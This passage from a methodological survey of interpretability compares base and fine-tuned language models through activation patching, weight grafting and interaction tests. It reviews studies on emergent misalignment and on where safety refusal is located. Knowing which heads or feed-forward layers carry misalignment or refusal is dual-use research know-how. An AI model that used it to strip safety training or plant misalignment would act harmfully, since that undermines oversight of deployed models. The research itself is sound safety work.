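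The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, and many layers had almost none. Changes in attention were spread more evenly, and the layers with the largest changes often didn't have the highest scores. In all four models, the states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of the internal change is "only weakly correlated" with causal relevance, although they don't give a correlation coefficient across layers.

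They checked that the chosen edges matter by replacing the activations on all 400 with the corrupted ones. This reduced task performance by 79 to 86 per cent, compared with 44 to 67 per cent for 400 edges chosen at random. Replacing random edges also reduced performance a lot, so much of what the models use for the task lies outside the top 400.

Li and colleagues looked for the largest change rather than the first, so their study is good evidence against choosing the layer that changed most, but it doesn't test the onset. Their importance scores measure which parts of the fine-tuned model now do the task, not which weight changes made the model different from its base. Layer 3 of network A would get a high score although training never changed its weights. All of their measures of change also include the difference that a layer inherits from the layers below, so the last layers could have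 changed most without receiving the most important weight changes. We would therefore expect the rankings by importance and by change to differ somewhat even if all the weight changes that mattered were in the important layers.

### Readable in one layer, effective in another

Experiments within a single model also show that the layer where a difference becomes visible can differ from the layer where an intervention changes the answer. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) examines why Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, says that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 in one prompt format but answers correctly in another. Viewed with the logit lens, the two runs looked similar until layer 25. At that layer, the first token of the right answer became the most probable token in the good format, while its probability stayed at 0.3 per cent in the bad one.

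The lens showed a difference at layer 25, but an intervention worked 15 layers earlier, at layer 10. When Sandoval copied complete states from the good run into the bad one at layers 23 to 28, the model produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output at layer 10 corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials, while the same swap at layer 9 or 11 failed. Copying the attention pattern at layer 10 in the opposite direction induced the error.

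The case is a good illustration but weak evidence. The 1,000 trials used the same question with random sampling switched off, so they mostly repeated one calculation. Of the five pairs of numbers that Sandoval tested, two produced the error, and the swap repaired only one of them. The paper is also inconsistent in places. It gives the probability of the right token at layer 25 as 22 per cent in the text but 58.5 per cent in a figure, and the main text describes the question-and-answer format as the bad one, while an appendix shows a question-and-answer prompt as the good one. The failed swaps around layer 25 are hard to interpret because the two prompts had different lengths, so copying states position by position probably put some of them at the wrong words. Sandoval also compared two prompts in one model, so the runs differed from the first layers onwards for reasons unrelated to training,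 although the logit lens didn't show this until layer 25.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found an early layer where a property was easy to read but changing it had almost no effect. They had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct write 28 conversations between two researchers planning a study, whose levels ranged from high-school student to professor but were never stated. They then trained probes to predict the partner's expertise from the model's state just before its next turn. Accuracy peaked at layer 8 of 80, at 79 per cent against 25 per cent for guessing, and fell to near chance by layer 40.

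To find where this information has an effect, they took pairs of conversations that differed in one participant's expertise and added the difference between the two states to one of the runs, one layer at a time. They measured the effect with a probe at the last layer, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the probe's output matches its output for the other conversation). The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40 on. A random vector of the same length produced no comparable rise.

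Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the model represents expertise early but only uses it in the second half of the network. Their result could instead reflect movement of information between token positions, as in the negation example. They seem to have changed the state only at the final position, so at layer 8 all the earlier positions still contained the original conversation, and the next 30 layers could read the partner's real level from there.

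It is also doubtful whether "used" is the right word. The effect is a change in a probe at the last layer, and probes for this property were already close to chance by the middle of the network, so it isn't clear how well this one measures expertise. The researchers report that late swaps replaced about a third of the five most probable next tokens, but that the divergence between the complete next-token distributions was only about 0.00000001. It is hard to see how both can be true unless those tokens were almost exactly tied. The experiment shows that a difference that is easy to read at layer 8 does not reach the end of the network when added there, but it does not yet show that expertise influences what the model writes.

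Even an edit that changes the output doesn't prove that the model normally uses the edited information. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied priming, in which a language model that has just processed a sentence like "I gave a book to her" is more likely to use the same construction again. The effect tends to be stronger when the construction is unusual for the verb. The researchers averaged the model's states over such examples and added the result, a steering vector, to its state while it processed a new sentence. This was enough to cause priming. The vectors also contained a measure of how surprising each example had been, and editing that measure changed the priming in the expected direction. Without the edit, however, vectors from more surprising examples did not produce stronger priming.

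## Swapping activations between the checkpoints

A readout can show that two checkpoints' states differ at a layer, but not that the difference affects the answer. Cross-model patching tests for that effect directly. The investigator runs both checkpoints on the same text, copies some activations from one into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Marín and Sandoval copied activations between runs of one model on two different texts. Here both runs use the same text, so the copied activations differ only because of training.

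### The procedure in both directions

1. Run the base and the descendant on the same tokens. Save their activations at the chosen site, such as the state after layer 12 or the output of one attention head, and record both scores.
2. Run the base again, but replace its activations at that site with the descendant's. All later layers compute their outputs as usual.
3. Run the descendant again with the base's activations at that site.
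4. Divide each change in score by the gap between the checkpoints.

For the patched base, this is the recovery formula given earlier, and the result is the share of the deviation reproduced. For the patched descendant, the formula becomes

share removed = (m of the descendant − m of the patched descendant) / (m of the descendant − m of the base)

The two shares can differ. Suppose the base scores 1 and the descendant scores 5. If the patched base scores 4, the copied activations reproduce 75 per cent of the deviation. If the patched descendant also scores 4, replacing those activations removes only 25 per cent. The activations can then produce most of the deviation in the base, but the descendant can also produce most of it without them.

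In Loos and Eberle's cache experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the original model adopted a habit of reasoning step by step when given the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model kept the habit when given the original's. Someone who had tested only whether the original's cache removed the habit would have concluded that the cache plays no part. The case isn't clear-cut, though, because the original model already reasoned this way fairly often.

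The investigator first runs the self-patch check, copying a checkpoint's activations back into its own run, which should leave the logits unchanged. The second control is for the effect of disturbing the network at all. If the investigator has selected five heads, they compare them with many random sets of five that have the same number of heads in each layer. Without this matching, the selected set could have a larger effect than the random sets only because its heads are in later layers, where the checkpoints usually differ more. The p-value formula for control fine-tunes also applies here, so ten random sets cannot give a p-value below 1/11.

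When the patch replaces a layer's whole state, there is no random set to draw for comparison. The natural substitute is a state from a control fine-tune, which also differs from the base model's but should not produce the behaviour.

### What a whole state brings with it

The layers above layer l receive only the state hₗ from the layers below. If the investigator replaces the base's hₗ with the descendant's at every token position, the rest of the run is identical to that of a network with the descendant's layers up to l and the base's layers after it. The patch therefore carries over the result of all the descendant's computation up to layer l, including the effects of changes made many layers earlier.

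For every deviation, recovery is 0 at layer 0 if the checkpoints share an embedding table, and 1 after the last layer if both runs use the same final normalisation and output matrix. A recovery of 0.9 at layer 20 shows that the state there carries most of the deviation in a form that the base's later layers can turn into the new answer, but the weights that produced it could be in an earlier layer, such as layer 3.

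In the three small networks from the previous section, the causal origin is layer 1 in network A, layers 1 and 3 together in network B, and layer 3 in network C. Layer 2 does nothing in any of them, but copying the state after layer 2 into the base of network A still gives a recovery of 1.

The layer where recovery rises most can depend on the direction of the patch, so it doesn't reliably identify the origin. The rise from layer l − 1 to layer l measures the effect of exchanging layer l's weights when all lower layers come from the descendant and all higher ones from the base. In network B, the deviation needs the changes to both layer 1 and layer 3, but recovery rises at only one of them in each direction. The share reproduced stays at 0 until layer 3, where it jumps to 1. The share removed is already 1 at layer 1, because the descendant's layer 3 has no effect without the change to layer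 1.

The change in how models judge the authorship of German texts is a real example of a deviation that later states carry but earlier weights produce. Exchanging weights had pointed to the early layers. When Laubrock swapped activations instead, the states at the positions after the text transferred the change from the middle of the network on, while the states of the text itself did not. Below the middle, the text's states contributed in one of the two models tested. An investigator who patched only the middle layers could easily have mistaken them for the origin of the change.

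Patching only a few positions is also not equivalent to running a mixed network, because the base's states remain at all other positions. If recovery is low, the deviation may simply be at those positions.

Descriptions of results often don't distinguish between layers that carry a difference and layers that produce it. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps one layer's hidden states between a base and a tuned model, measures how the preference between a good and a bad answer changes, and calls this change the "causal contribution" of that layer's activations. The term is defensible for activations. But if the hidden states are the complete residual stream, the number for layer 20 includes whatever layers 1 to 19 contributed, so these numbers shouldn't be read as a ranking of the layers that training changed. Sun and colleagues more carefully describe such a patch as showing where information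 becomes causally effective, for example at a bottleneck where several signals come together.

### Replacing a single component

A narrower patch replaces only what one attention head or feed-forward block adds to the stream. If a is the component's output, the base's state after the patch is

h′ = h(base) + a(descendant) − a(base)

so the differences in all other components stay out. For the three networks, these are the recoveries when copying from the descendant into the base:

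| Copied activation | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete state after layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete state after layer 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete state after layer 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output of layer 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of layer 2 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of layer 3 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The narrower patch correctly rules out layer 2, but it does not isolate changed weights, because patching the output of layer 3 gives full recovery in network A, where layer 3 never changed. Running the base's version of the component on the descendant's input, as in the previous section's split, shows how much of the change in output the old weights would have produced.

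*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of cross-model patching to explain an odd side effect of training. Goat and FLoat, two versions of Llama 7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, had become better at tracking which object is in which box. After seven statements such as "The apple is in Box F", the models had to complete "Box F contains the". Llama was right 66 per cent of the time and the two fine-tuned models 82 per cent.

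The researchers first found 72 attention heads in Llama that score 66 per cent when every other head's output is replaced by its average. The same 72 heads scored 73 per cent in Goat and 72 per cent in FLoat, while random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. So heads that already did this job in the base account for most of the descendants' ability. The heads form four groups. One collects information within each statement, two find the position of the right object and pass it on, and the last group, called "value fetchers", looks up the object at that position and copies it to the end of the prompt.

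They then ran Llama, replacing the outputs of one group of heads at a time with those from a descendant. Replacing only the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to the descendant's level. Replacing the outputs of the heads that pass on the position gave a smaller but substantial improvement.

This is good evidence that the improvement reaches the answer through the value fetchers, but it doesn't show that training improved those heads. They copy what earlier layers stored at the object's position and rely on other heads to find that position, so changes in earlier layers could explain their better output. The benefit from the position heads fits this explanation. Prakash and colleagues suspect that part of the gain comes from additional heads in the fine-tuned models, whose own circuits had 175 heads and roughly contained the original 72.

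### Repairing harmful fine-tunes

More recent studies have copied activations in the opposite direction, from base to descendant, to remove unwanted behaviour. A model fine-tuned on one kind of harmful advice may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. They asked whether the three resulting models rely on the same attention heads.

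For each model, they took 50 prompts, each with one harmful and one harmless answer, and averaged the difference between the states the two answers produced at layer 23. This gave a direction associated with misalignment. They then copied each of the 368 heads below that layer, one at a time, from the fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far the state at layer 23 turned towards that direction. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all three models, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18 (counting from 0).

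On ten new prompts, copying the top five heads together into the original model closed about 22 per cent of the gap in this internal measure for the medical model, 48 per cent for the financial one and 52 per cent for the sports one. Copying a random set of heads from the same layers closed 3 to 5 per cent.

The behavioural test did the reverse, replacing the five heads in each fine-tuned model with the original's while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. The table gives the share of answers that another language model judged misaligned, out of 16 answers to each of nine prompts. The last column is an average over ten layer-matched sets.

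| Fine-tuned on | Unpatched | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In every model, patching the selected heads reduced misalignment more than patching any of the ten random sets. Only coherent answers could count as misaligned, so a patch that made answers incoherent would also have lowered these rates, but the number of coherent answers rose slightly in all three models. The financial and sports results are convincing despite the small number of prompts. The medical effect is weaker, with the selected heads reducing misalignment by only 10.6 percentage points more than the random ones (interval 1.7 to 20.2).

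Haseeb and Tahir also copied the three shared heads between the fine-tuned models. The copied heads' average effect on the receiving model's preference between fixed harmful and harmless answers was 0.59 to 1.19 times that of the model's own heads. Copying a model's heads into itself reproduced its original scores, as it should.

The experiment does not establish whether the heads are sufficient. Copying them into the original model moved an internal direction, but the researchers did not test whether it made that model's written answers harmful. They also state that patching heads captures differences from earlier layers and does not isolate the responsible weight changes.

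A less formal experiment, with one training run for each of two models, repaired a version of Qwen2.5 7B that gave bad medical advice. The experimenter divided the network into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of the feed-forward layers, then shortlisted the 200 units whose weights had changed most. A greedy search copied units from the original model one at a time, keeping each that made safe options more likely on multiple-choice medical questions, unless the score on unrelated science questions fell too far. The search ended with 17 units, all of them attention heads in layers 12 to 19.

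A language model that did not know which version had written which answer then rated the answers to 36 new questions:

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, with 17 heads from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |

With a looser limit on the science score, the same procedure found 14 units in Llama 3.1 8B and raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original.

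The controls support the result less strongly than the ratings do. The 17 heads improved the multiple-choice score by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units, but the random units were apparently not matched by layer. The selected heads also raised the science score by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to medicine.

The experimenter concluded that the bad advice is easy to remove but hard to install. However, the attempt to install it used a single direction, taken from the average difference between the two models, rather than the 17 heads. Adding this direction to the original model reduced its multiple-choice preference for safe options from 25.1 logits to −0.2, but 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 12 after adding a random direction of the same length. This is a good reason to check written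 answers as well as logits, which alone would suggest complete success. It doesn't show that the 17 heads could not install the behaviour, because the experimenter never copied them from the fine-tuned model into the original.

### When later layers repair the damage

Patching can also understate a component's contribution. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when another component stops working. Suppose a head in layer 10 of the descendant adds 2 to the score, and a head in layer 14 adds 2 minus whatever the first head has added. If we replace the first head's output with the base's, which we take to be 0, the second head adds 2 and the score stays at 2. The share removed is 0, although the first head normally supplies the whole effect.

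Replacing both heads at once reveals the problem, because the score then falls to 0. This is a reason to patch groups of components as well as single ones. When Prakash and colleagues reduced their circuit from 90 heads to 72, they allowed for redundancy by testing what each head contributed with other heads already switched off. Another check is to repeat the patch while holding the later heads at their unpatched outputs. In the example, the score would then drop by 2, the first head's direct effect.

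Redundancy may be common. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two reward models, which score answers and are used to train other models to write better answers. Nadaf compared each component's direct contribution to the final score with the effect of patching it. The average rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03, so the components that added most to the score were not the ones whose replacement changed it most. Nadaf suggests that redundant pathways compensate, though normalisation and attention could also cause some of the mismatch.

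### Patching along a few directions

An even narrower patch copies only the part of the difference that lies along chosen directions:

h′ = h(base) + P(h(descendant) − h(base))

where P projects onto those directions. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in certain "Fourier planes" into its base hardly changed the base's accuracy, which went from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent. Copying 16 directions in which the two models' states at layer 18 differed brought the base to between 91 and 94 per cent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

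That percentage is not a recovery as defined here, because the base already had a good part of that accuracy. The paper also reports a patched accuracy of 73.0 per cent. If this comes from the patch with 16 directions, recovery is about 84 to 89 per cent. This is still high for so few directions, which suggests that most of the useful difference at this layer is simple. The result does not show how many layers produced that difference.

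Makelov and colleagues found a trap in patches of this kind. They compared two prompts in one model, but the algebra is the same for two checkpoints. Suppose an investigator searches for a single direction v whose patch has the largest effect on the answer:

h′ = h(base) + (v·h(descendant) − v·h(base)) v

The search can succeed by combining two directions that are each unrelated to the deviation. Along the first, which is disconnected, the checkpoints differ by an amount d, but no later layer reads it. Along the second, which is dormant, the checkpoints do not differ, but a change would affect the answer. With

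v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

the difference along v is d/√2, and the patch moves the state by d/2 along each of the two directions. If d is 4, it pushes the dormant direction by 2, although both checkpoints had the same value there. The answer changes, and v seems to carry the deviation when in fact the patch has created a new cause.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real model, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The direction was inside a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task.

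Patching the two parts separately tests for the illusion. The disconnected part has no effect because later layers do not use it, and the dormant part has none because there is no difference to copy. If v has a large effect and neither of its parts does, the result is an illusion. Inside a feed-forward layer, the disconnected part is the part of v that the output matrix maps to zero. Makelov and colleagues argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem, and they recommend looking for evidence about the mechanism besides the effect on the answer.

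Replacing the complete state avoids this problem, because every coordinate takes the value it has in the other checkpoint. The 16 directions above probably avoid it too. If they are the directions in which the two models differ most, the models must differ at least somewhat in each one.

### States that neither checkpoint produces

Copying one head into the base creates a state with one contribution from the descendant and all the others from the base. It may be a state that neither checkpoint ever produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a network's natural states fill a circle of radius r around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from the centre. In real models, they found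 that three common kinds of intervention produced states further from the natural ones than natural states are from each other.

This does no harm if later layers ignore the unnatural part. If the next weight matrix W maps it to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the computation continues as before. The harmful case is one where the patch activates a route that never operates on normal inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues constructed a network with such a route, a unit that computes

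max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit's output is 0 for all four. To turn a B state into an A state, one adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the first B state to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and raises the unit's output to 0.5. The network then outputs A, but only because of this unit, which plays no part in how it normally recognises A. The experiment would still seem to confirm that the difference vector encodes the class.

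The effect of an unnatural state can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extension of the example, the patched network gives the expected answer while a context input stays below 0.75, but switches to a third class above that. Without the patch, the input would have to reach 1 to cause the switch. The researchers therefore recommend testing a patch in many contexts and reporting how far it moves the states from their normal range.

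Nadaf's software includes a check based on this idea. It measures the distance of a patched state h from a set of ordinary states with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

A step of a given size counts as a greater distance in directions where ordinary states vary little. The software labels a distant state harmless if the patch has a small effect and pernicious if the effect is large. We would treat the pernicious label only as a reason to look further, because a patch that acts on the real mechanism should also have a large effect.

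Another difficulty in comparing checkpoints is that the descendant's states lie outside the base's normal range partly because of the deviation under study, so some distance is unavoidable. States from a control fine-tune can show how much distance to expect from training in general.

Projecting the patched state back into the region of natural states is a stricter test, and it removed the effect in the example with classes A and B. For patches along learned directions, Grant, Han and colleagues propose an extra training objective that keeps the patched states close to natural ones. On synthetic data, it reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They stress that a smaller distance reduces but does not eliminate the risk of hidden routes, and that they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

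Reading the output can reveal more obvious damage. Loos and Eberle took models fine-tuned to convert English sentences into a formal structure and ran them with the original model's cache throughout. Between 17 and 41 per cent of the answers turned into repetitive loops. A drop in the success rate there is partly caused by the network breaking down, and is not evidence that the cache holds the skill.

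### The four-cell test

In network B, copying the descendant's late layers or its upstream state alone changes nothing, and only the combination produces the deviation. Zhou designed a test for this kind of dependence. Choose a boundary in the network, and let U be the upstream state that enters it and L the late stack of layers after it. Each can come from the base (B) or the descendant (D), which gives four runs. The score Y(U, L) of each run is the logit of the token that the descendant prefers minus the logit of the token that the base prefers. The effect of exchanging the late stack is then

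Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B) with the base's upstream state

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) with the descendant's upstream state

and the interaction is

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

If C is zero, the new late layers have the same effect on either state. If it is positive, they have more effect on states from their own checkpoint. For the three small networks, with the boundary after layer 2 and the output as the score, the results are:

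| Network | Y(U_B, L_B) | Y(U_B, L_D) | Y(U_D, L_B) | Y(U_D, L_D) | Δ_B | Δ_D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The test separates three networks whose activations are identical. The interaction alone would not, since it is zero for both network A and network C, so Zhou recommends reporting it together with Δ_B. The whole gap between the checkpoints is

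Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B) = [Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_B)] + Δ_B + C

where the bracket is the effect of the new upstream state on the old late layers. In network A the bracket accounts for the whole gap, in network C it is Δ_B, and in network B it is the interaction.

The interaction is symmetrical, so it is equally correct to say that the early changes depend on the late ones. The interaction also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the score starts at −4 logits and each of two changes adds 2, with or without the other. The interaction in logits is then zero. Converted to probabilities, the four scores are 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, which gives an interaction of 0.28. This is a good reason to use logits, as Zhou does.

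Zhou found tokens to compare by letting both checkpoints continue the same prompt until their most probable next tokens differed. All four runs then processed the full text up to that point, with the upstream state exchanged at every position. The late layers recomputed their own keys and values, and the descendant's normalisation and output matrix converted all four results to logits. Patching a checkpoint's own state into itself reproduced its logits exactly.

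### Results from released models

OpenMath2, a descendant of Llama 3.1 8B, is the real model that resembles network C from the previous section. On mathematical prompts, its late layers moved the score by 3.43 logits when they received the base model's state and by 3.28 when they received OpenMath2's own state. The interaction is −0.15, and its interval includes zero.

The pattern is different for the five base and instruction-tuned pairs from the opening section, which have between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The late stack's average effect is 0.76 logits with the base's state and 2.44 with the descendant's, a difference (the interaction) of 1.68. The interaction is positive in every pair, ranging from 1.25 in Llama to 2.53 in Mistral.

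These differences can change which token the model outputs. Exchanging the late stack made the descendant's token the most probable in 22 per cent of cases with the base's upstream state, and in 51 per cent with the descendant's. A single token can also affect whether the final answer is correct. Zhou had two instruction-tuned models solve mathematical word problems and forced the first token on which descendant and base differed in substance. Accuracy was 3.2 and 2.5 percentage points higher for the two models with the descendant's token than with the base's.

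The obvious objection is that the mixed networks are unnatural. The descendant's late layers have learned to work with its own states, so they might do badly on the base's for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour. Several of Zhou's checks bear on this:

- Aligning the two checkpoints' states by the best rotation hardly changed the average interaction (1.609 before and 1.615 after), so a simple mismatch of coordinates is not the cause.
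- The average interaction was positive at every boundary from 40 per cent of the depth to the last layer, though it fell from 1.67 to 0.34.
- At random later disagreements it was 56 per cent as large as at the first one. The choice of token therefore inflates the figure but doesn't create it.
- Training Llama 3.1 8B further on code or biomedical text gave interactions of −0.002 and 0.018 on general prompts, so further training does not automatically produce a positive value.

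The last check would be stronger if these two models had changed as much as the instruction-tuned ones. OpenMath2 is a better counterexample because its late layers clearly learned a lot and still worked when given the base model's states. The mixed networks are still unnatural, and Zhou doesn't claim otherwise.

The choice of prompts also affects the interaction. The biomedical model's value rose to 0.28 on biomedical prompts, and OpenMath2's fell to −0.54 on a general set of 1,400 prompts. The final version of Tulu, which descends from the same base, reached 2.20 on that general set. Architecture cannot explain these differences because the models share a base, but the released models differ in data, objectives and amount of training, and the comparison cannot show which of these matters.

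### Changing only the cue

Zhou therefore trained two groups of models that differed only in how the prompts specified the answer format. One group's prompts used ordinary English, while the other's used an invented code such as "::DAX::", which meant nothing to the base model. Both groups were trained to answer the same short problems in four formats: plain text, the structured text formats JSON and XML, and the answer spelled backwards. The target answers, number of examples and training settings were also identical. All the models learned the task almost perfectly.

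The models trained with codes had the larger interaction, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3 4B (95 per cent interval 3.07 to 9.47) and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B (2.11 to 6.70). The difference was positive for all three random seeds in both models. Zhou suggests that an ordinary instruction already puts the base model into a state that the new late layers can use, while the early layers have to learn what a code means before the late layers can use it.

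The direction of this result is better supported than its size. The score compares the target token with a competitor. Zhou changed the rule for choosing the competitor during the analysis because the first rule usually picked different competitors for the two groups. Without any competitor, the difference for Qwen falls to 2.15 logits, with an interval that barely excludes zero (0.06 to 5.05), while Llama's stays at 4.13. Two of the three Llama models trained with codes also had negative interactions, around −2.5. They count as more dependent on their own upstream state only relative to their counterparts, which were at −3.8 or below.

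This experiment shows that a feature of the training can change how strongly late layers depend on earlier ones. It doesn't show where the network stores the meaning of a code. Zhou describes C as a local measure of dependence and "not a claim that one training stage caused a particular layer to change". In a 32-layer model with the boundary after the first 19 layers, a large interaction means that changes somewhere in those 19 work together with changes somewhere in the last 13. The test treats each group as a block, so it can't identify which layers within either group are involved.

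## Swapping weights between the checkpoints

A component whose activations carry the deviation may only be passing on or amplifying a signal from the layers below. In network A, for example, copying layer 3's output into the base reproduces the whole deviation, but copying its *weights* would have no effect because they are the same in both checkpoints. An investigator should therefore swap a layer's weights before calling it the origin.

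### Grafting and restoration

Weight grafting puts selected descendant weights into the base, and weight restoration puts selected base weights back into the descendant. It is best to do both for every part of the network:

1. Divide all the parameters into parts, such as single layers or blocks of four. The embedding table is a part too, as is the output matrix with the final normalisation.
2. Copy the descendant's weights for one part, S, into the base. Run this hybrid on the chosen prompts and record the score m.
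3. Copy the base's weights for S into the descendant and record the score again.
4. Divide each change in score by the gap between the checkpoints to get the share reproduced and the share removed, as for activation patches.

Grafting every part at once must reproduce the descendant's logits. If it doesn't, the code has missed some parameters.

These are the results for the three small networks:

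| Layer exchanged | A: reproduced / removed | B: reproduced / removed | C: reproduced / removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

The table gives the correct origin in each case, although for network B only the restorations reveal it.

Restoring S in the descendant creates the same network as grafting everything *except* S into the base. The share that restoring S removes is therefore 1 minus the share that grafting the rest reproduces. Grafting S tests what its changes can do alone, whereas restoring S tests what the other changes can do without them.

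The swapped parts can also be smaller than a layer. For an attention head, Sun and colleagues exchange only the query and output weights, because in many models several heads share key and value weights. The shared weights then have to be swapped as a separate part. For a feed-forward neuron, they exchange the input and output weights together.

Every graft needs a comparison with grafts of the same size. A block of four layers can be compared with the other blocks of four, and a set of 50 neurons with random sets of 50 that match its count in each layer. A second comparison uses the same layers from a control fine-tune. If those layers have the same effect, the effect doesn't depend on the training material under study.

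A small set of weights can be enough to reproduce a skill. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, an earlier paper on grafting by Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, used an optimisation to choose individual parameters and found that about 0.01 per cent of them accounted for more than 95 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance. The base model may already have had part of that performance, so this figure isn't the share of the improvement from fine-tuning that the parameters recovered. Other sets of the same size might also work, so the result shows that the chosen parameters are nearly sufficient but not that they are necessary.

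### Redundancy and joint need

Suppose that training changes two blocks of layers, P and Q, and raises the score from 0 to 4. The blocks could share the work in several ways:

| | Base | P grafted | Q grafted | Both grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Joint need | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the redundant case, restoring only P or only Q leaves the score at 4, while restoring both lowers it to 0. When the deviation needs both blocks, grafting either block alone does not produce it, and restoring either block removes it entirely.

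Single effects therefore need not sum to the whole. The two grafts add up to 8 in the redundant case and to 0 in the case of joint need, while the two restorations add up to 0 and 8. The difference comes from the interaction

I = v(both) − v(P) − v(Q) + v(neither)

where v is the score of the hybrid with those blocks from the descendant. It is 0 in the additive case, −4 in the redundant case and 4 in the case of joint need. This is the same quantity as in the four-cell test, but P and Q no longer have to be the lower and upper layers. Rearranging the formula gives

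effect of restoring P = effect of grafting P + I

where both effects are in points of the score. If Q stands for everything in the network except P, one graft and one restoration are enough to measure how much P's effect depends on the other changes.

Single swaps can miss more when more blocks are involved. If any one of three blocks is enough to cause the deviation, restoring two of them leaves it in place. In that case it helps to restore a large set first, such as half the network, and then shrink the set as long as the deviation doesn't return. Building up a set by grafting one block at a time works less well when the deviation needs several blocks, because grafting any single block has almost no effect and the choice of first block depends on noise.

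To divide the whole deviation among the blocks, one can start from the base, graft the blocks one at a time, record how much the deviation increases at each step, and average each block's increases over all possible orders. These averages, known as Shapley values, always add up to the whole deviation. With eight blocks there are 40,320 orders but only 256 different hybrids, so the calculation is practical. With 32 separate layers there are more than four billion hybrids, so one has to sample orders at random.

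The averages also don't show whether the blocks are redundant or the deviation needs both. P's average is 2 in either case. If the blocks are redundant, P adds 4 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. If the deviation needs both, P adds 0 when it comes first and 4 when it comes second. Which blocks to repair depends on which case applies, so the averages should be accompanied by the results of the single grafts and restorations.

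### Transplanting refusal

Both kinds of departure from simple addition occur in an experiment on refusing harmful requests. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) studied two pairs of models. One pair is a 28-layer DeepSeek model and its safety-trained version, RealSafe-R1-7B. The other is the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B and a safety-trained relative. The researchers kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered, so a hybrid's recovery equals the share of prompts it refuses.

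In a test on 100 such prompts, grafting all of RealSafe's feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals, while grafting all of its attention weights produced 8. Zong and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward networks produce most of the refusal behaviour. This is probably right for these models, but the feed-forward graft replaced several times as many weights as the attention graft. If the effects of the two grafts add up, 31 refusals remain unexplained. The feed-forward graft also transferred more of RealSafe's mistaken refusals. Of 100 harmless prompts that RealSafe wrongly refused, the hybrid with its feed-forward weights refused 33, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid.

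They then grafted the feed-forward weights of four layers at a time. These are the numbers of refusals on 30 prompts from one benchmark, TwinPrompt, with layers counted from 0:

| Layers grafted | RealSafe pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 1 |
| 8–11 | 7 | 2 |
| 12–15 | 6 | 0 |
| 16–19 | 3 | 0 |
| 20–23 | 3 | 0 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 |
| 28–31 | – | 0 |
| *Sum of the single blocks* | *25* | *3* |
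| All blocks together | 19 | 21 |

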